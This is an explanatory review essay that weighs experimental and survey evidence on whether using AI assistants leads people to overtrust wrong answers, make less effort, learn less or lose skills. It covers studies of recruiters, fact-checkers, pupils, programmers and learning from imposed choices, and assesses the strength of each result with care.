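People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that people who enjoyed effortful thinking less were easier to persuade.

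### Confidence in wrong answers

In the first study, people with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Their scores were only about five points higher, so the gap between confidence and performance grew from roughly 20 points to 26. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who had faced more wrong answers. In the third study, where people rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Still, the answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be correct.

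People noticed some of the errors, since they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, but they accepted most of the wrong answers they consulted. It isn't unreasonable to be more confident in an answer from a source that is usually good, so the mistake is about how reliable the tool is. It would be more worrying if they came away with a higher opinion of their own reasoning, but Shaw and Nave asked only how confident people were in the answers.

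*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could also decline to answer, and the AI's advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with access to the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, and their confidence was about two and a half times as high. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers people would have got right, as well as leading them to answer questions they would have skipped. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this, and the paper concludes that AI had changed their willingness to use their judgement but not their capacity to do so. That fits Shaw and Nave's third study, though neither experiment could rule out a loss of capacity over months of use.

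*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in themselves rose and fell with the confidence that an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident in themselves after it was gone, and immediate feedback reduced this effect but did not remove it. If this holds more generally, people can come to think better of their own judgement just because an AI sounded sure.

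### Why a better AI can lead to less effort

In Shaw and Nave's studies, the chatbot was wrong far more often than people would expect. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) argues that a system that is usually right, which most employers would rather buy, can lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention.

His argument rests on a simple model. Suppose a correct hiring decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and studying the application takes effort she values at 0.2 but always reveals the right decision. If the AI leaves her 75% sure, accepting its recommendation is worth 0.75 to her and studying the application is worth 0.8, so she studies it. If a better AI leaves her 85% sure, accepting its recommendation is worth 0.85, so she accepts it without studying the application. The better AI therefore lowers her accuracy from 100% to 85%.

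She is acting sensibly and is better off with the better AI. Her employer gets worse decisions because it benefits from her effort but doesn't have to make that effort itself. The result is this stark only because Dell'Acqua assumes, for simplicity, that effort in the model always leads to the right answer.

To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical ability, so he knew which candidates were above the threshold. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters first practised on 12 applications with feedback, and those assigned an AI had it for eight of these. The main results come from the other 32 applications, which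 they judged without feedback. The table's figures are calculated from his regression estimates, which exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10, weighted by confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
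| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were less accurate than those with the 75%-accurate AI. The data support this only for the score that took recruiters' confidence into account, and even there the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5).

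The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work longer, rather than the better one making them less attentive. Recruiters clicked on about the same number of items in each application whichever AI they had, so the extra time may have gone into puzzling over doubtful recommendations.

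No group with AI did worse than the group without it in Dell'Acqua's study, but popular accounts have made the result sound stronger. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from *Co-Intelligence* in which Ethan Mollick claims that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Mollick also claims that those with high-quality AI became less skilled in their own judgement, but Dell'Acqua never tested them without the AI afterwards.

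In his own summary, he says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. But recruiters without AI also improved, by about three percentage points between the first and second halves of the 32 applications. The lead of the recruiters with the weaker AI was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second, so the weaker AI doesn't seem to have made people learn faster.

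### How people can undervalue AI and still lean on it

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave AI too little weight. The researchers asked 1,501 people online to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true. People could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and saw the correct answer after each statement.

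Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and would have scored 73.3% by copying the AI. But they used their own judgment rather than copying it, because they were right about 62% of the time when the AI gave a probability of 50%. When it gave a probability above 69% or below 33%, they would have done better by following it.

At the same time, they spent less time on a statement when the AI was more confident, about 40% less when it gave the statement a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%. Some of this difference may not have been caused by the AI, because the statements it was confident about seem to have been easier. In a second experiment, people were more accurate on those statements even when they couldn't see its estimates. Showing people the estimates reduced the average time per statement from 48 seconds to 45, or about 6%.

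People can do less checking because of an AI's answer and still give that answer too little weight, since they decide how much to investigate before they decide how much to trust what they found. Suppose an AI rates a statement as 90% likely to be true. Because that rating is high, a woman checking the statement only takes a quick look online, where she finds a line that seems to contradict it. Evidence from a search that quick might be right only 60% of the time, in which case the statement is still about 86% likely to be true. But if she thinks her evidence is right 90% of the time, she will put the probability at 50%, which gives the AI's rating too little weight.

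Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people gave the AI's predictions about the right weight but gave their own information far too much. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters show the same combination. Those whose AI was right about 85% of the time could have matched that by accepting every recommendation, but they were right only 74% of the time. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overruled it in about 15% of cases. They may well have been paying too little attention, but they would have made better decisions by following the AI more often.

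Shaw and Nave's participants followed four out of five wrong answers, so they seem to have behaved quite differently from the fact-checkers. But they had chosen to ask the chatbot, and it gave them a finished answer with an explanation, often the answer they already had in mind. The fact-checkers saw a percentage whether they wanted it or not and had to make the judgement themselves. How often people accept wrong advice probably depends a lot on how they get it, so 80% shouldn't be taken as typical of AI in general.

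### What people miss when the advice is right

Agarwal and colleagues found that reduced effort did little harm to accuracy in their experiment, and that showing people the AI's estimate was worthwhile overall. Someone who cares only about the current decision may therefore be right to work less. But they can also learn less as a result, because people learn even from effort that the decision turns out not to need.

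Suppose an AI rates a statement about a Norwegian lake as 95% likely to be true. A man accepts this after five seconds, and the statement is true. He has learned one fact, and perhaps that the AI is reliable on lakes. If he had looked it up, he would have read about the lake and perhaps the region around it. He also made no prediction of his own that he could check against the result.

Dell'Acqua's model can include this with one extra number. Suppose that studying an application also teaches the recruiter something worth 0.1 to her in later decisions. Studying is then worth 0.9 instead of 0.8, so she should do it even when the AI leaves her 85% sure. But she will skip it if she doesn't notice that benefit, or if the benefit would go to her employer after she has left. If the AI leaves her 95% sure, she should skip studying even if she counts the benefit. Nearly all the recommendations she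 accepts will be right, so she will have little reason to notice what she isn't learning.

Neither experiment tested whether people who spent less time on a case knew less about the subject afterwards, so this is only an argument about what people could miss. But the incentive to make the effort will probably weaken as AI improves. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker, the best way of dividing the statements between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving them all to the AI.

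### Do people know what they don't know?

If people could tell what they no longer understood, they could decide when to practise and when to let the AI do the work. Psychologists call judging one's own knowledge and competence metacognition. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues studied it in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (*Information Systems Research*, 2022). In their experiments, people and an AI classified images, and either could pass images to the other. Results improved when the AI passed images to people, but not when people passed images to the AI. This was because people were poor at judging which images they would get wrong on their own, not because they were reluctant to use the AI.

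Looking things up can make people worse at judging how much they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil had some people search the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while others answered without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, even when they hadn't found a useful answer. Their searches can't have taught them much about the unrelated subjects, so they had probably mistaken access to information for their own knowledge.

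These experiments used search engines, and a chatbot could make the illusion stronger or weaker. A chatbot gives people a finished explanation, so they don't have to choose a page and find the explanation in it, as they do with a search engine. This may make it easier for them to feel that they understand, but it may also make it more obvious that they didn't do the work themselves.

In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?*, Macnamara and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern about skills. They argue that AI could speed up experts' loss of skill and stop beginners from acquiring it, and that neither group would necessarily notice because their work with the AI remains good. The paper draws on earlier research into automation and learning and reports no new experiment, so it gives a reason to look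 for unnoticed decline but doesn't show how common it is.

Some people do see the risk, as the experienced pilots in Ebbatson's study did, but those pilots could remember flying by hand. Someone who has only ever drafted contracts with AI has no memory of doing it alone, and might not suspect a problem until the AI was unavailable.

### What workers say about their own thinking

Surveys cover much more of ordinary working life than these experiments do. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

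The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking could have several explanations. Trusting the AI may lead people to think less, as it seems to have done in the experiments. People may also trust it most with routine tasks that never needed much thought. People who are confident in their own abilities may think more carefully, or may just be more likely to describe themselves as careful thinkers.

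*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tracked opinions over three survey rounds. The share of people who believed all the AI's answers to simple problems were correct rose from 22% in the first round to 48% in the third, or from about four people to 11. The share who thought only some of the answers were correct also rose, from 17% to 22%. With so few people, neither change means much, and these beliefs don't show whether the AI's answers were actually correct.

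Self-reports are more useful for some questions than others. People have a fair idea of whether they are working less than they used to, and Agarwal and colleagues' data allow a partial check of this. In the first experiment, people said they had used an outside source for 64% of the statements but clicked the provided search link for only 36%. They may have searched in other ways, so this doesn't prove that they exaggerated. In the second experiment, both figures were lower when people could see the AI's estimates, which suggests that self-reports can at least reflect a change in effort.

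Surveys are much less useful for finding out whether someone has lost knowledge or skill. To answer accurately, a person would need to remember how well she used to do the task and know how well she would do it alone now. If she never works without the AI, she has no recent experience of her own ability, and Li and colleagues' result suggests that an AI's confident manner may have raised her opinion of herself. A survey can't distinguish someone who has kept her skill from someone who has lost it without noticing, because both would say they were fine.

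## What can people still do when the AI is taken away?

Testing people without AI can reveal a loss of skill that a survey would miss, and researchers have run a number of experiments that end with such a test. In the best ones, they randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it.

Researchers can randomise whether people have AI and what the AI will do, such as giving answers or only hints. How people use it is much harder to randomise, because they decide what to ask. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, sorted the trials by what they randomised and found that none had randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves. Claims about good and bad ways to use AI therefore mostly rest on comparisons between people who chose to use it differently and who probably differed in other ways too.

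### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-5) next to the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had the solution to each problem, so people could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and asked everyone to solve three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how well they did.

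People who'd had the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone from the start solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This result is hard to trust because of how the researchers excluded people. They left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could solve those problems by copying its answers. The rules removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If all 49 would have failed every test problem, including them would bring both groups to about 55%, and the difference would disappear. That is the most extreme assumption, but people who couldn't do the early problems probably wouldn't have done well on the later ones.

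Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in their second experiment by giving everyone three easy problems beforehand and using those to decide whom to exclude. This time, the people without AI had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and they lost it when the AI group lost the chatbot. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the other group 77%, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group skipped 10% and the other group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

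In the third experiment, 168 people answered five reading comprehension questions with or without the chatbot, then three more on their own. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the other group 89% (*d* = −0.42). The AI group skipped 8% of the questions, about 20 in total, and the other group skipped 1%, or two or three. Liu and colleagues also counted an answer as skipped if it came within five seconds.

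The two better experiments give fairly good evidence that people do worse straight after losing the AI, by a small to moderate amount. The evidence that they give up more is weaker, since it relies mainly on those 20 or so questions. Everyone was also paid the same, so skipping shows only how hard people will work for no extra reward. Pupils in an exam might behave differently. Shaw and Nave's participants, for example, checked answers more carefully when they earned a bonus and got feedback.

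### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used the chatbot.

| | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI throughout | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI, mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, mainly asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
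| Had AI, said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

These figures seem to show harm from answers but not from hints, though some of the people who asked for answers might have scored badly without them. The people who had the chatbot but didn't use it scored 12 points higher than the group that never had one. The chatbot can hardly have taught them fractions, so they were probably better or keener to begin with. If so, the people who asked for answers may have been worse to begin with.

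The groups had not differed significantly on the three problems they solved beforehand. But those problems needed one step and the test problems needed three, so someone with a shaky grasp of fractions could do well on the first set and badly on the second. This difference in difficulty also affects another comparison in the study, in which people who asked for answers scored 11 points lower than before, while the group without AI scored about the same. Liu and colleagues say these comparisons don't necessarily show cause and effect.

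The researchers suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI, but tested neither. Instant answers may make unaided work feel slower and harder, and people who never work alone may not find out what they are capable of. A simpler explanation for the AI group's lower scores is that the group without AI had just practised on 11 problems. Anyone in that group who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution, whereas people who copied the chatbot's answers made no mistakes to learn from.

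### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much longer trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to KQED, teachers in autumn 2023 went over a maths lesson they had taught before, and then whole classrooms practised in one of three ways chosen at random. Some used an open chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version set up as a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and the rest had only their notes and textbook. The trial covered about 50 classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. Afterwards the pupils took an exam with no help.

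During practice, pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the tutor group did about the same. These percentages are relative, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 marks in the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

Pupils who used textbooks had the lowest practice scores of the three groups, but on the exam they did at least as well as pupils who had used either AI. Even the tutor, which more than doubled practice scores, didn't measurably improve what pupils could do alone. In the earlier formula, *S* rose a great deal while *h* fell or stayed the same.

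Classrooms were assigned the chatbot at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that it caused the lower exam scores. Bastani and colleagues think this happened because pupils used it as a "crutch", but that explanation is less certain. KQED reports that the researchers also gave the tutor the correct solutions, so it made fewer mistakes than the open chatbot. Pupils with the open chatbot may have learned less because they copied its answers, or because some of the answers were wrong.

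The trial's results are also less precise because it assigned 50 whole classrooms rather than 1,000 individual pupils, and a good teacher or a disruptive class affects everyone in the room. This matters most for the tutor because, as Fan points out, failing to detect a loss doesn't establish that the hints prevented one.

### Programmers learning a new library

People have already met fractions and school maths, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning from scratch. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution. All the programmers had 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI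 on how Trio works, in which they had to read code, find bugs and explain concepts.

InfoQ (2026) reports that programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some programmers in that group spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant.

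Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, the same figure as in the Turkish trial, but they mean 17 percentage points. Programmers with AI scored about a quarter lower than those without it. The effect is large (*d* = 0.74), but with 52 people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The groups also weren't perfectly matched. Six people in the group without AI had full marks on a preliminary quiz about this kind of programming, compared with three in the AI group, but the AI group had been faster in a warm-up task.

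More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although InfoQ calls them mostly junior. So even people who know their field well can miss out on learning something new in it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant. People who left the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. People who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. People who let it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The slowest group, who kept asking it to fix their bugs, took 31 minutes and scored 24%.

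These differences come from only 26 people in the AI group, or about four for each pattern, and they chose how to work. Someone who is curious about a library probably asks more conceptual questions and also remembers more of the answers. The researchers think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The AI group did worst on the quiz questions about finding bugs, which fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

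### Puzzles with more and less helpful AI

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, found hints that AI harms learning less when it does more of people's thinking for them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if doing people's thinking is how AI harms learning. People had to put six objects in order using logical clues. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone for another eight. The analysis covers 132 people, randomly assigned to have no AI, an AI that would reveal the position of one object, or an AI that would reveal the positions of three. The help was always correct, but people lost a fifth of a point for asking for it.

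In the last eight minutes, people whose AI had revealed three positions did about as well as people who'd had no AI. Those whose AI had revealed only one did worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, especially since the AI sometimes revealed a position that was already in the clues. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference had a p-value of 0.08, which isn't significant by the usual standard. The result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that weak help is worse than strong help.

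The more informative AI may also have widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Without AI, people who had started in the better half later placed 4.8 objects correctly per minute, and those in the weaker half placed 3.4. With the AI that revealed three positions, the figures were 5.2 and 2.6. Each average comes from about 20 people, so these figures are imprecise. The weaker half also asked for help sooner and more often, and they were slightly more likely than the better half to believe they had found a strategy.

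The comparison between heavy and light users wasn't randomised. Wu and colleagues matched each AI user with a non-user who had scored similarly in the first eight minutes. The 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, later placed 4.2 of six objects correctly, while their matches placed 5.0. The heavy users were also slower, taking 116 seconds per puzzle compared with 78. The 36 light users did at least as well as their matches.

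This apparent evidence that only frequent help is harmful has the same weakness as the comparison between answers and hints. Of the 90 people who could ask for help, 30 never did, and the pool of possible matches included them. People who don't ask for help are likely to be the ones who feel they are learning the task. Matching on eight minutes of earlier performance can't remove that difference.

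*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar three-part experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help in the middle part later got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Scores with the AI also overestimated how well people would do alone. Again, people had chosen whether to ask.

### Years of practice in competitive programming

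In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and enter rated contests. Yao linked some of them to the records of two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC).

He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in people's practice records. Someone who gets code from an AI should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, users' Codeforces ratings rose by about 18 points less (6% of the average gain) for each standard deviation increase in these signs. This was true only of people who hadn't reached the elite competitions. Among programmers who started in the AI era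 and got to the ICPC, a bigger shift towards the same signs went with better team scores, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055).

Yao's explanation is that AI replaces practice for some people and adds to it for others, and that only the second group gets through the ICPC qualifying rounds. This could be right, but a programmer who has become very good also solves more problems on the first attempt, with or without AI. The signs may therefore partly measure skill, which would explain the better ICPC scores even if AI didn't help. Highly skilled users may also have less room to improve their ratings.

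Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests, so its ratings don't reliably measure unassisted skill. The study's only supervised scores come from the ICPC, and those were positively associated with AI-style practice. Since nobody assigned these programmers to use AI, the study shows which patterns occurred together over several years, but not whether AI caused them.

### Whether the difference lasts

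Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the chatbot, and they acknowledge that the effect might have gone by the next day. Few studies test people after a longer delay. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test of what they remembered 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, adds that they were college students researching a presentation. They may well have given good presentations despite remembering less later.

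*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a far longer period, using data on 3.2 million interactions with a commercial maths-learning platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, pupils spent less time on the kinds of problems that a chatbot could easily solve. When later tested on those problems, they did worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones.

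That study was not randomised, but a general decline in pupils' maths, after the pandemic for example, should have lowered results in both supervised and unsupervised tests. The results fit much better with pupils cheating on the unsupervised tests and with pupils learning less from practice. Changes in which pupils took the supervised tests could still explain part of the fall.

### People who kept some of what the AI taught them

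AI can also leave people better at working alone. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. According to *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026), the 5,172 workers resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained most. Yao reports that during occasional outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it. Less experienced workers had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

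An outage is close to an unassisted test, and it is realistic because the workers were doing their ordinary jobs. However, workers hadn't been randomly assigned to use the assistant, so the researchers had to separate its effect on learning from what people would have picked up on the job anyway. The researchers also measured how fast people worked during the outages, which doesn't show how well they understood the customers' problems.

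Tsipursky suggests that these workers learned because they could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next one. A pupil who copies the answer to an equation gets no comparable practice or feedback. Tsipursky presents this explanation as a hypothesis, since no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

Some randomised trials also found gains. In one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), which Fan describes, 211 people took supervised tests. When tested without AI, those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the AI to explain things. Those who had used it to produce text lost their gains once they no longer had it. This last comparison again depends on how people chose to use the AI.

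In an experiment that Yao summarises, Autor and colleagues (2026) gave practising patent lawyers AI for three months. The AI improved their drafting while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers did better than their counterparts in the comparison group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The trials that found no overall difference may therefore have missed gains for some people and losses for others.

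Sometimes the benefit disappears along with the AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants could no longer do the work without it. The consultants had never been data scientists, so they hadn't lost a skill, but their managers might easily have thought they had learned data science.

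### Can AI weaken memory and attention?

None of these trials measured general mental capacity, which Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish from skill in *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They expect people who hand work over to AI completely to lose skills or fail to acquire them. They are much less worried about basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which they describe as "stubbornly resistant" to change.

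Their main argument comes from research on brain training. People who practise a memory task get better at that task, but the improvement rarely spreads to others. They seem to use their existing capacity more efficiently rather than gain more. If months of practice don't increase working memory, a few months of letting a chatbot write emails probably won't reduce it.

This argument is sensible but indirect. Practice that doesn't improve an ability might still help maintain it, as walking keeps people mobile without making them athletes. Cash and colleagues also mention schooling as an exception, because it is associated with modest improvements in basic abilities. Since schooling starts early and lasts for years, they leave open whether using AI from early childhood or for decades could have an effect. They cite no study that measured these abilities before and after long use of AI.

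In Dolan's article about the review, the reassurance comes after several more worrying findings, including brain scans that show less activity while people use AI. A person who hands over a task will probably use her brain less during it, as she would with a calculator. The scans don't show that she couldn't do the task afterwards.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

Most of the trials cover minutes or weeks, and their participants knew they were in a study. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated the accounting for fixed assets (things a business owns and uses long-term, such as machines and buildings). When the firm stopped using the software, the staff unexpectedly found that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves.

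Neither the accountants nor their managers had noticed the problem while the software was running, even though the accountants were still responsible for the results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which relying on the software made people complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, checked its output less and didn't keep up their own knowledge, so they had to rely on it even more. Managers became complacent too, so nobody made sure that the organisation kept the knowledge. This is a real example of what Huang and Vishnoi modelled, and it also shows that a whole organisation can lose knowledge along with its members.

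A single case can show that this happens but not how often. The researchers studied it afterwards, with no measure of what the staff could do before they had the software and no similar firm for comparison. A firm can lose a skill even if none of its employees forget anything, because experienced people leave and their successors learn only how to use the software. The software was also conventional automation, not a chatbot, so the main lesson for AI is about how long a loss can go unnoticed.

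### Lost knowledge, missed learning and lost motivation

The table sets out how far each of the main studies can separate lost knowledge from missed learning and lost motivation.

| Study | What chance decided | What people chose or researchers only observed | What the unassisted results can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | AI or no AI | Asking for answers, hints or nothing | Less benefit from practice and less persistence, partly mixed together |
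| Bastani and colleagues | Chatbot, tutor or textbook, by classroom | How pupils used the AI | Less benefit from practice |
| Shen and Tamkin | AI or no AI | Six ways of using it | Knowledge never gained |
| Wu and colleagues | No AI, one position or three | Heavy or light use | Slower improvement in a new skill |
| Yao | Nothing | Signs of AI use in practice records | Whether AI-style practice goes with contest results |
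| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Nothing | Use of the assistant before outages | Speed that workers kept |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Nothing | Years of reliance on software | Missing skill, whether forgotten or never acquired |

The strongest evidence is that people fail to learn new things, rather than that they forget what they knew. Nobody in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had used Trio before, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people generally got better at the puzzles between the first and last parts, so the groups that did worse had mostly improved less rather than got worse. The Turkish pupils had seen the material before, but the trial compared them with other classes and didn't measure whether individual pupils got worse.

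Only Liu and colleagues tried to measure motivation, and their figures allow a rough check of how much it matters. In the second experiment, people who had been given AI earlier solved about 79% of the test problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for people who hadn't. Giving up therefore can't explain the whole difference, though someone who isn't trying very hard can also enter a wrong answer. Lost knowledge is the least convincing explanation for that experiment, because adults are very unlikely to have forgotten how to multiply fractions in ten minutes.

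Researchers would need a long randomised trial to show that AI makes people lose knowledge they already have, and none exists yet for colonoscopy. The trial with patent lawyers comes closest to this, and its senior lawyers got better. Professional deskilling is therefore plausible and has some observational support, but these randomised trials don't demonstrate it.

Many of the trials are also small. Fan cites a review by Liang and colleagues (2026) of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard for detecting an effect. Small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find, and journals are more likely to publish them if they find an effect.

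The trials provide little evidence about why people learn less. Wu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after each puzzle, so heavy users of the AI had the same chance as everyone else to compare the solution with what they expected. The heavy users still did worse later, but the researchers did not ask them what they had expected, or whether they credited themselves or the AI for a correct answer.

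Most of the trials also tested short chat sessions. Liu and colleagues' participants had the chatbot for about ten minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's for up to 35. Even people who copied every answer had the problem on their screen and had to ask for help with it. An AI agent that works alone for hours can take over the intermediate steps too. A programmer who gives it a job in the morning and reads its summary after lunch may never find out which problems came up, let alone try to solve them. None of these trials tested what people can do by themselves after a year of working that way.

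## Do people learn less from choices they did not make?

A pupil who copies a chatbot's answer makes fewer decisions, but also gets less practice and thinks less. Trials that end by taking the AI away therefore can't show whether giving up the choice is harmful by itself. Psychologists can isolate the effect of choosing in simpler tasks, where everyone presses the same keys and sees the same kinds of results, and the only difference is who decides which key to press.

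### How researchers measure learning from an imposed choice

In the standard experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two keys or two symbols on a screen. Each option gives a reward with a probability she has to work out from the results. On free trials she picks for herself, while on imposed trials the computer tells her which option to take. The researchers estimate her learning rate for each kind of trial.

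An imposed choice reveals nothing about what she believes, because she would press that key anyway. To find out what she learned from it, the researchers have to look at her next free choices. They usually assume that she follows a rule like this one:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*βD*))

*P* is the chance that she presses the left key, *D* is how much more she values the left key than the right, and *β* is how consistently she acts on her estimates.

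Suppose she values both keys at 0.5, the computer tells her to press the left one, and it pays. With a learning rate of 0.4, her estimate for the left key rises to 0.7, and if *β* is 5, she has a 73% chance of pressing it on the next free trial. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate rises only to 0.55 and the chance is 56%. The researchers can't tell these learning rates apart from one trial, but over hundreds of trials they can find the rates that best fit her choices.

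### Slower learning from instructions

Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019), in *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, gave 20 people 1,600 trials each. One key won a point 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, and a press that didn't win lost a point. The keys swapped roles at unpredictable moments, so people had to keep learning. An arrow on the screen showed which key to press, or pointed both ways when people could choose. The researchers asked people to learn equally from both kinds of trial.

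People had higher learning rates on free trials than on instructed ones (*d* = 0.88). They learned least when the instruction went against what they seemed to believe at the time. When the instruction agreed with their belief, they still learned less than on free trials, though that result only just reached significance (p = 0.043).

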